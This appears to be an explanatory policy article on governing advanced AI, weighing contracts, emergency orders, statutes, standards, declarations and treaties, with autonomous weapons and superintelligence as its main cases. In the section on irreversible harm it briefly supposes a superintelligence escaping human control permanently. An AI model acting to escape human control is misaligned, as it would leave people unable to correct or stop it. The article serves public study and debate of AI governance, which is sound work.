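# Governing advanced AI case by case or by binding international rules agreed in advance

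## The two approaches and the tools each uses

Governments, companies and international bodies limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. Under case-by-case governance, they decide each matter separately, through a contract, an emergency order or a response to an incident, and each decision binds only those involved. Under a preventive framework, many states agree on rules before the harm occurs. Binding treaties cover nuclear technology, aviation and research on pathogens. In *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), the London think tank Chatham House found no equivalent for AI and observed that companies and officials were deciding in contract negotiations whether an AI system may kill without human oversight.

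AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian uses and military or harmful ones. This is clearest in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, does office work and writes software. Anthropic has said that US national security agencies also use it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A government that banned the underlying technique would ban the office work too. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas is sceptical of such bans partly for this reason, as Chesterman (2026) recounts in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of Maas's book on global AI governance. Maas would rather regulate what AI systems can do.

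### One question and six ways to answer it

May an AI system choose a human target and attack it, with no person approving the choice?

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes two related categories: human-supervised weapons, whose attacks an operator can watch and halt, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has picked.

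Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends partly on how an army chooses to operate it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. Other weapons rely less on an operator. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, which arguably meets the Pentagon's definition, though its targets are machines. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a munition that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous and that can reportedly pick and attack targets without an operator.

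States have no common definition of autonomous weapons. They also dispute what human control means, beyond the general idea that people should understand, direct and be able to stop a use of force. The Pentagon uses a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can meet by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. So US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, although some news reports have claimed it does.

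At least six tools could settle the question, and the Pentagon has already used one of them, the contract clause. In February 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, agreed to supply models for classified military work. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the main terms. The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, but it may not let the system "independently direct autonomous weapons" where a law, a regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. The department's directive asks for human judgment, which is less than control in the ordinary sense, so the clause may forbid rather little unless another rule requires control. OpenAI also relies on its technical set-up. It offers the models only through the cloud, with safety filters that it runs itself, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device.

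An emergency order is faster. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, after the company had refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The order removed a supplier but did not settle whether AI should be used for these purposes. An order waiving the review of a new autonomous weapon would come closer to settling that. Such weapons normally need approval from several senior officials, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

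A legislature could settle the matter by statute. The US Congress has so far asked mainly for information: notice within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, a yearly report on autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and notice of each waiver. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly had tried to go further by adding a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association reported the panel's approval in July, in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The annual bill moves slowly and covers many other subjects. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) dates from 8 December and includes separate divisions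 on water projects and forests.

A technical standard, an agreed specification for building, testing or documenting a system, works less directly, by setting what a weapon must demonstrate before anyone fields it. Directive 3000.09 already requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the Pentagon has to test it again. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standardised methods for testing AI in national security work. Such standards don't settle the moral question of whether a machine should make the choice, and many governments could still want to forbid a weapon that passes every test.

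Groups of states use the two remaining tools. A political declaration is a public commitment that creates no legal duty. The US State Department issued one on military AI and autonomy in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later. A treaty or protocol legally binds the states that join it. The natural forum for one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026 the parties failed to agree on negotiating a binding text, as JURIST reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide on its legal form.

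| Tool | Who decides | Who must obey | Speed | Enforcement | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | A company and a government agency | Those two parties | Days to months | Termination or a later dispute; technical controls where the company runs the system | Amendment, termination or expiry |
| Emergency order | A president, minister or senior official | Agencies under that official, and suppliers who want their business | Hours to days | Chain of command; exclusion from government work | A new order or a court ruling |
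| National statute | A legislature | Everyone whom the statute covers, which can include the military | Months to years | Courts, budgets and reports to the legislature | Repeal or amendment by a new vote |
| Technical standard | Specialists in agencies or standards bodies | Anyone whom a contract, order or statute obliges to comply | Months in one government, usually longer among many | Tests before use | Revision by the body that wrote it |
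| Political declaration | The governments that endorse it | Nobody, in law | Months | Reputation and pressure from other states | A government stops honouring it |
| Treaty | States, by consensus in the CCW | States that join | Years | National law, plus any inspections the parties agree to | Withdrawal or amendment under the treaty's own terms |

The rows of the table partly depend on each other. OpenAI's clause relies on department policy, which is set out mainly in Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 the president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and Congress has reserved only a right to be told about the change. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes cannot loosen it. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that outsiders cannot judge how that provision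 works without the full agreement. In any case, the government interprets the terms first, and a formal dispute would end months or years after the contested use.

### When a limit arrives, and how many it covers

A limit can come before or after harm, whether it covers one party or many, and there are examples of all four combinations. So "case by case" doesn't have to mean "after the fact", nor "international" "in advance".

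A state can act on its own before harm occurs. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 without waiting for one to cause a disaster. Senator Kelly's provision would also be preventive, and it would bind only the United States. A contract can be preventive too. As of April 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no public sign that the Pentagon was running Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, so Anthropic and OpenAI were bargaining over a use that was not yet publicly known to have happened.

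A single state can also act on its own, after a technology is already causing harm. The standard example is air pollution from cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes a country that put "millions of dirty cars on the road first" and only then began to clean them up.

Treaties and international institutions have often been reactions too. Chesterman traces the modern taboo against chemical weapons largely to the trenches of the First World War, the United Nations to the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. States have less often acted together in advance, but they did so in 1995, when the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons before armies were using them widely.

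A preventive framework therefore covers just one of the four combinations, in which many parties act before harm occurs. Case-by-case governance can act before or after harm. A national statute fits neither label well, because it is a general rule for future cases that a single state makes for itself. People can want early limits without wanting a treaty, or want a treaty but be willing to wait for better evidence.

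It can also be hard to say whether rules come before or after the technology they govern. A UN report in 2021 described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, where forces had sent Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters. The manufacturer disputes that the drones acted autonomously. If states adopt a protocol in 2028, it will come before autonomous weapons are common but perhaps well after they were first used against people.

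### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge gave the best-known argument against waiting until a technology's effects are clear before choosing a tool to govern it. A young technology is easy to change because its design is still unsettled and few people depend on it. But nobody can yet tell what to change, because the effects show up only as people build the technology at scale and arrange their work around it. By the time the effects are clear, companies, workers and customers have a stake in keeping things as they are, and change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming", in Collingridge's words as quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012).

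Regulators have erred by restricting too much and by restricting too little. Chesterman cites the US moratorium on stem-cell research in 2001, after which the country fell behind in the field, and the struggle to deal with the harms of social media after two decades of inaction.

Some technologies have been controlled well since 1980, which would be impossible if the dilemma were taken literally. Collingridge drew mainly on the experience of nuclear power, pollution and the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that civil aviation and nuclear power went on to have good safety records in most countries, even though Collingridge saw nuclear power as the clearest case of the dilemma. Both had relatively few facilities, competent operators and several layers of protection. Control has also worked where a new technology brought a familiar danger, because regulators who already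 understand a pollutant do not need to understand every machine that emits it.

It has gone worse where the cause of harm is new, where the harm depends heavily on how people and governments react, or where the technology is a loose and expanding set of capabilities. Frontier models seem to fit all three descriptions fairly well. Autonomous weapons are a more mixed case, because the effects of explosives on people are well known, but the ways targeting software may fail on a battlefield are much less familiar.

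The dilemma concerns timing. It has no direct bearing on how many states should act, but it does affect the choice of tool, because some tools take longer to put in place. States that want a treaty have to start negotiating years ahead, when they know least. Officials writing a contract can wait until a buyer wants a specific system for a specific job, but the buyer may soon come to depend on that system. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that US commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used government powers to keep it if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it.

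Supporters of case-by-case governance want officials and companies to set limits as decisions come up, when they can see the system, its use and any harm it has done. Supporters of preventive frameworks want many states to agree on binding rules before harm occurs, while the technology can still be changed. Supporters of a third approach want governments to build the tests, reporting channels and draft rules now, and to make the rules binding once there is enough evidence or political will.

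## The case for deciding case by case

Supporters of case-by-case governance disagree about how many limits AI needs. Some want very few. Others expect to need many, but want officials to find them through experience or draw them from existing laws and institutions. Four arguments recur: early rules rest on guesses, elected governments should decide military use, treaties benefit those who break them, and existing law is enough. Several supporters make one of these arguments but reject another.

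### Early rules rest on guesses

Anyone who writes a rule early has to guess how the technology will work. If the technology changes within months, the guess can be wrong before the rule takes effect. A treaty is also hard to amend once many states have joined. An official deciding whether to allow one system for one job can look at that system's test results and reverse the decision a year later.

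In March 2026, delegates to the Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) argued over whether an autonomous weapon is one that selects and engages targets, or one that also identifies them. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session, records Italy asking for all three functions. Panama feared that adding "identifies" could exclude most of the systems it wanted to regulate. A treaty would have to settle on one wording, which would partly be a guess because it would also apply to weapons that nobody has built yet.

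US diplomats have used this argument for years. The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding text because states still had basic disagreements. In September 2026 the US delegation said fast-moving technology was one reason a shared description of these weapons had taken so long. It wanted future talks to keep up with new technology and military practice, partly through voluntary exchanges between governments, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. India also asked for rules that could keep pace and would not impede legitimate research.

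Policy inside one government can move much faster. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy was its third in four years aimed at speeding up adoption. Such quick revision might seem unstable to a company or an ally trying to plan around American policy.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Geneva expert group, thinks that waiting has risks too. "We will be overtaken by technological developments," he told Reuters in a report carried by Al-Monitor (2026). Drafters can also write rules about what people must do, which go out of date more slowly than rules about machines. A duty to keep someone able to stop an attack still applies when a company releases a new model. Collingridge's dilemma also limits how easily governments can reverse single decisions, so it matters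 how often they withdraw a system after bad results and how long they take. If commanders usually keep the system because their units rely on it, the knowledge argument is much weaker.

### Elected governments should decide military use

Voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon, but not the head of an AI company or a foreign government that wants to restrict their army. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) compares the AI vendor to Lockheed Martin, which nobody would want choosing missions for the F-35 fighters it sells to the military. He also asks readers who sympathise with Anthropic to imagine a different president in 2029, facing an AI company that refuses to support civil rights enforcement. That president should be free to drop the company.

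Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, made a version of this view policy in a memo dated 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He argues mainly that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, so the side that learns and adopts fastest will win. He therefore wants the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and to get feedback from operators "within days not years".

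He accepts that this is risky but writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system reliably does what people intend. The memo contains no estimate of either risk.

If speed decides the race, anything that slows adoption is a "blocker", and Hegseth's list of blockers includes contracting, data sharing, and testing and certification. He wants officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and he creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He treats vendors' restrictions much the same way. The department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and within 180 days its contracts for AI services must contain an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use an AI system for any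 lawful purpose, whatever the vendor's policy.

The memo makes a much stronger case that delay is dangerous than that the department should judge its own conduct. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, supplies more of the missing argument. He describes the Pentagon's position as being that the government is responsible for obeying the law and a vendor need not build compliance into its code. Castro agrees that the Pentagon should have the final say over lawful use. But he points out that aerospace contractors routinely set safety standards and operating limits for what they sell, which makes the F-35 a weaker example than it first seems.

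Rozenshtein and Castro both conclude that Congress should write the rules. Their point is hard to answer from within the authority argument, because anyone who would overrule a company for the sake of democratic control also has reason to distrust terms that one cabinet secretary negotiates in private. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* also complains that "some men in a room" were setting the terms. In Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, Judge Lin declined to rule on autonomous weapons or surveillance. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed with her that a court should not decide those issues and argued that Congress has the power to.

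The objection to foreign control is weaker, because a state chooses whether to join a treaty, and in the United States the Senate must consent. Whether the authority argument favours deciding case by case therefore depends on what Congress does. Hegseth's board cannot waive a statute, but Congress has so far asked mainly for reports. As long as that continues, the "elected government" making these decisions is in practice the president and his appointees.

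### Treaties help those who cheat

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes the case from rivalry most bluntly. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies.

Supporters of deciding case by case argue first that an agreement on AI would not end the political conflict between the United States and China. The two countries want different world orders, and AI gives each more power to pursue its own. Each would therefore still want whatever the agreement forbade.

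Some advocates of deciding case by case give two reasons why China has called for international rules on AI. The first is that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party could make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. The second is that China is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so a rule that slowed everyone who obeyed it would help China catch up.

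Dodge and Hochberg do not think inspections or ceilings can work for computing time, trained models or engineering talent. Inspectors can count missiles in their silos, but an AI model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon with "no inspectable change in inventory". The two disclose that the ideas in this part of the paper came from a conversation between one of them and Claude, and that Claude wrote most of the text, which they then edited.

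They cite Germany, which broke the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. In both cases, they argue, the democracies kept to the terms and the other side did not. They also blame Atoms for Peace, a 1950s US programme that shared civilian nuclear technology, for helping some countries towards nuclear weapons.

Dodge and Hochberg instead want the United States to act without its rivals' agreement and to set strict limits only on their AI. They argue that it should develop AI as quickly as possible and, with its allies, deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the chips, software, cloud access and expertise they need. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years.

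Some of their evidence fits the conclusion poorly. They say other governments knew that Germany was breaking the Versailles treaty and did nothing. Those governments lacked the will to act, and better inspection would not have changed that. They also use chip smuggling to argue that nobody could enforce a treaty, then recommend stricter controls on the same chips. Export controls need cooperation from allies, while a treaty would need access inside China, but a government that can track chips well enough to withhold them has already done part of the work of checking compliance with a treaty.

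Rivals have also cooperated before. In the 1960s the US defence secretary Robert McNamara thought eight more states, including Sweden and Australia, might have nuclear weapons by 1973. The United States and the Soviet Union then formed what Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* calls "a tacit partnership", which led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. That treaty mainly restrained other countries, so it is better evidence that Washington and Beijing could keep dangerous AI from third parties than that they would limit themselves. The Soviet Union cheated on the later biological weapons treaty, which supports Dodge and Hochberg.

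Much depends on whether inspectors could detect a serious breach before the cheater gained an advantage others could not undo. This may vary by rule. A large data centre is hard to hide, but an army can change a drone's targeting software overnight.

### Why the nuclear model fits AI badly

Dodge and Hochberg reject arms control for AI altogether. Others object only to copying the nuclear kind, which leaders of AI companies have themselves suggested. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has held up the International Atomic Energy Agency as a guide, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for an agency on that scale. The agency inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) rejected the comparison early on, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation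 Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) sets out three differences:

- Nuclear technology has few uses, and the bomb is the one that matters most in world politics. AI is useful across the economy, and most of its military uses are not weapons.
- Making a bomb takes plutonium or enriched uranium, which a group of suppliers can withhold. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, dominates their production, but smugglers have moved many to China, better algorithms reduce the number needed, and anyone can copy a trained model.
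- Even a crude bomb transforms a country's position. The value of AI rises gradually with its performance, so there is no single threshold for a treaty to guard. A future superintelligence might create one, as AI Frontiers concedes.

This is a good argument against an "IAEA for AI" that tried to control the technology as a whole, but a weak one against rules on particular uses, because a ban on machines choosing human targets would not require anyone to count chips. AI Frontiers does not oppose international rules, and its preferred models include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a binding treaty. It calls for limits that grow out of standards and existing institutions, a position very different from Dodge and Hochberg's.

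The two papers also disagree about chips. AI Frontiers predicts that Chinese companies will eventually catch up and argues that export controls can probably delay them by only a few years, whereas Dodge and Hochberg's whole policy depends on that delay. Researchers can measure how long the most dangerous AI systems will need scarce hardware, and the answer is relevant to arguments both for and against the nuclear model.

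### Existing law is enough

An army that uses autonomous weapons must already obey the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. Its forces must distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and take precautions before attacking. A commander who releases a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from farmers into a valley where both are present already breaks this law, so a new treaty against such an attack would repeat an existing ban. Outside war, regulators of consumer products and bank lending already cover many uses of AI.

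The United States made this case in Geneva throughout 2026. In March its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The delegation argued that the law already requires human judgment where it matters, that commanders and operators remain accountable, and that a fixed standard would handicap forces whose enemies ignore it. The right amount of human input also varies. A system shooting down incoming drones may need less of it than a munition circling over a city. The United States preferred guidelines to a treaty, with support from Russia, India and Turkey, according to Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026).

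Some governments go further and argue that new restrictions could lead to more deaths. Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce harm under the law of war, and that it saw no convincing case for "preventive" restrictions. In an earlier statement to the talks, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the United States also treated better compliance with the law as a benefit worth pursuing.

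Weapons reviews, in which lawyers check a new weapon before an army uses it, are supposed to make the general rules effective. A protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes these reviews a legal duty for "many states", as Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) notes, but not for all. The United States has not joined that protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy. Some other American safeguards are not law, including the directive behind OpenAI's clause, as Lawfare points out.

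France replies that governments wrote the law of war before anyone had autonomous weapons in mind, so states need to agree on how it applies to these weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a text that also adds "specific measures" for the problems they raise, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks. The US delegation conceded part of this in September, when it said the matters still to settle included how the existing rules apply and when armies should review a modified weapon.

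The Lieber Institute's article also describes a case in which the law applied and people were nominally in charge. During the war in Gaza, Israel's Lavender system produced tens of thousands of potential human targets, and operators reportedly spent as little as twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike. Lavender only recommends targets, and Israel's rules differed from American ones. The case is still a warning about relying on human judgment without specifying how much is enough, though a treaty that merely required human approval would have had the same gap.

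A treaty would add little if different armies reviewed the same weapon under existing law and reached the same verdict. Austria instead expects a "myriad of national approaches". The voluntary exchanges that the United States proposes could help show whether armies reach the same verdicts, but armies seldom publish their weapons reviews.

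## The case for binding rules agreed in advance

Case-by-case governance depends on learning from experience. Supporters of binding rules think this fails for the worst harms, because a government may not get a second chance, or may by then depend too much on the technology to give it up. They also doubt that rivals will hold back on their own, and they don't think private deals should decide who may be killed or watched.

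### Harm that cannot be undone

An agency can amend a badly drafted contract, but some harms from AI could be irreversible, such as a nuclear missile launched on an AI system's bad advice or an engineered virus that is already spreading. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task, which might escape human control permanently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything.

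Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause until things look bad, because nobody can reliably predict when a system in training will become dangerous. A dangerous system may therefore exist before anyone has been warned. Governments would then have to control everyone running a copy as well as everyone training a new one, which would take far more intrusive checks. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar legal argument that the precautionary principle requires states to act before the scientific evidence is conclusive, since it may be too late once it is.

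Most people in the survey thought a disaster less likely than that, but the argument does not depend on a high probability. Governments can repeal a rule that proves too strict, though some benefits will have been lost, while a rule that comes too late may follow a disaster that cannot be repaired. But too much caution might also do permanent harm, if Dodge and Hochberg are right that a treaty would help China overtake the United States. So the argument is strongest where both sides would lose, as in an accidental nuclear war, and weaker for ordinary weapons. If a drone kills a farmer by mistake, the death is irreversible, but the army can still learn from the mistake and withdraw the drone.

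### Restraint costs more after adoption

Supporters base their second argument on Collingridge's dilemma. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the space for restraint "narrows considerably" once companies release a capability and nuclear planners adopt it. US commanders' reported dependence on Claude suggests that this can happen quickly.

There is also a technical reason to agree rules for frontier models soon, because the rules become harder to enforce as training takes less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to train a model to a given standard falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do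 that many in a week. Inspectors might manage to watch every data centre big enough to train the model today, but they would struggle to watch every university lab that could train it by then.

None of this proves that an early rule would be good. Someone who expects the rule to be badly wrong can accept that waiting has serious drawbacks and still prefer to wait.

### Why rivals build what both would rather forgo

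Suppose two states are each deciding whether to build a new weapon. The numbers show how much each state values the outcome.

| | State B restrains | State B builds |
|---|---|---|
| State A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| State A builds | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, thinks the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma in military AI. In this dilemma, two sides, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or build. If A expects B to hold back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by building, so it builds. If A expects B to build, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by building, so it still builds. B faces the same choice, so both build and get 1, though both could have had 3. Neither has made a mistake, and better information about the other's plans would not have helped.

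A promise to restrain changes nothing by itself, because a lone builder still gets 4, compared with 3 for joint restraint. A binding agreement has to reduce the payoff from cheating to less than 3, which takes a penalty of more than 1, perhaps through sanctions or lost trade. It could also raise the reward for joint restraint above 4, for instance by sharing civilian technology.

Suppose the agreement imposes a penalty of 2 on a state that builds alone. Cheating then yields a payoff of 2, which is less than mutual restraint yields, so neither state wants to build while the other restrains. But if A thinks B is building anyway, A still prefers building, which yields 1, to restraining, which yields 0, and the race can start again. The agreement therefore has to reassure each state that the other is complying, which depends on how well they can detect cheating. If the penalty applied to every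 builder, even when both were building, restraint would be the better choice whatever the other state did. That would require an enforcer more powerful than either state, and the United States and China have none above them.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, ranks the outcomes in the same order and also finds that a race remains possible under a monitored agreement. Gan's model includes time as well. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a follower that cheats can catch up. In one illustrative scenario, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but less than six months two years later.

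Among other things, the simple game leaves out that rivals meet again. If each state holds back until the other builds, and then builds forever, a state that cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every later one. Holding back is then the better choice for a state that values the next round at least a third as much as the current one, as long as neither state knows which round will be the last. This could describe drones, which armies buy and update every year. It is a worse fit for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could replace human thinking in most work, because the game ends once someone develops AGI, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Repetition can also make the rivalry worse, as it did in the model that Root (2026) built in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General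 Intelligence*.

The payoffs are also uncertain, and changing them can change the game. Abraham and colleagues include a loss that both countries suffer if either develops AGI recklessly. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country beats a hasty one a quarter of the time. Two careful countries can each expect 6. A country that rushes alone can expect 8, minus the shared loss. If that loss is below 2, a country does better by rushing, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, each country prefers to be careful as long as the other is, which makes the game a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

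*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which holding back serves each state's own interest if it can trust its rivals to do the same. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear-armed state. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it finished, and losing control of the result could destroy the winner. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) agrees that a pause can serve each state's own interest, if the state thinks losing control would be bad enough. It also finds that the scope for a pause looks limited today and that racing is most tempting when the two sides are nearly level. An estimate cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

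A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably need real penalties, because each army could gain by cheating. A treaty on superintelligence might need only good reassurance that both sides were complying, provided both governments believed in the danger.

### Who may set rules on killing and surveillance

The people a military AI system might watch or kill have no say in the contract for it. Congress could represent Americans, as Rozenshtein and Castro want, but not a foreign family living next to a target. Shaw and colleagues hold that people affected by new rules should help shape them. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists and politicians called for global rules on AI, such as bans on using it to launch nuclear weapons or conduct mass surveillance (Jackson, 2025, *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*).

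In April 2026 Anthropic voluntarily restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) credits the company for this but says the industry has often stopped short of restricting its commercially valuable models. The paper calls for a standing forum in which developers and outside experts decide together which capabilities need limits.

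This argument is stronger against private contracts than against national laws. Like a treaty, a statute has public authority, and many of the governments that would negotiate a treaty do not answer to voters. Governments that use AI to watch their own citizens also have little reason to sign a ban on doing so. The case for a treaty is stronger when AI is used to kill in war, because no single legislature represents the people on both sides.

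### Anticipatory arms control

Shaw, Herzog and Potter use the term "anticipatory arms control" for efforts to secure restraint before a technology arrives in forms that are already militarised or hard to restrict. On 8 and 9 April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where all three work, brought more than 100 experts from governments, universities, national laboratories and AI companies to Asilomar in California. The choice of site recalled a 1975 conference there on the risks of recombinant DNA. The meeting's secretariat later adopted seven principles, which Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) set out in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*:

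- AI must protect human survival by strengthening the barriers against nuclear and biological weapons.
- People must keep meaningful control of any decision to use nuclear weapons and be able to override AI, even under severe time pressure.
- AI governance must strengthen non-proliferation and strategic stability.
- AI developers must help to foresee and govern risks, which includes assessing new capabilities before release.
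- Anyone who uses AI to monitor weapons programmes must do so responsibly, with people accountable for the conclusions.
- AI governance must include the whole world.
- AI must not enable disinformation about these weapons or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

These principles bind no state and do not cover conventional autonomous weapons. Shaw and colleagues themselves say that AI fits poorly with older treaties, which limited things that states could define and monitor. The diplomatic setting is also unpromising. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document, and negotiators had already removed every reference to AI from the draft. The organisers plan a second Asilomar meeting for April 2027, with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research as a partner.

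### What a full framework would contain

A full preventive framework would start with a few prohibitions, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Another, proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross, would ban autonomous weapons that target people. States would accept a duty to keep the remaining legal uses under human control, defined precisely enough to rule out the 20-second approvals reported in Gaza. Shared testing standards would let armies compare their reviews of the same weapon. The framework would also need an international body to check compliance and keep the technical rules current.

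Rules, enforcement and audits are not much use separately. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares AI rules to taxation, where a tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold it from wages and auditors look for fraud. People ignore rules that nobody enforces, and auditors without a clear rule cannot tell what counts as cheating.

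Methods for checking compliance are the least developed part of binding AI rules. Inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons to tell banned Soviet SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s, which looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, find no comparable test that could reveal a dangerous AI system before it did harm.

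### A draft treaty for frontier AI

Scher and colleagues drafted a fifteen-article treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation. It would forbid its parties to build superintelligence or to let anyone under their jurisdiction do so. Since nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence, the draft limits the number of calculations used in training. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Existing models could receive no more than 10²³ calculations of further training. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

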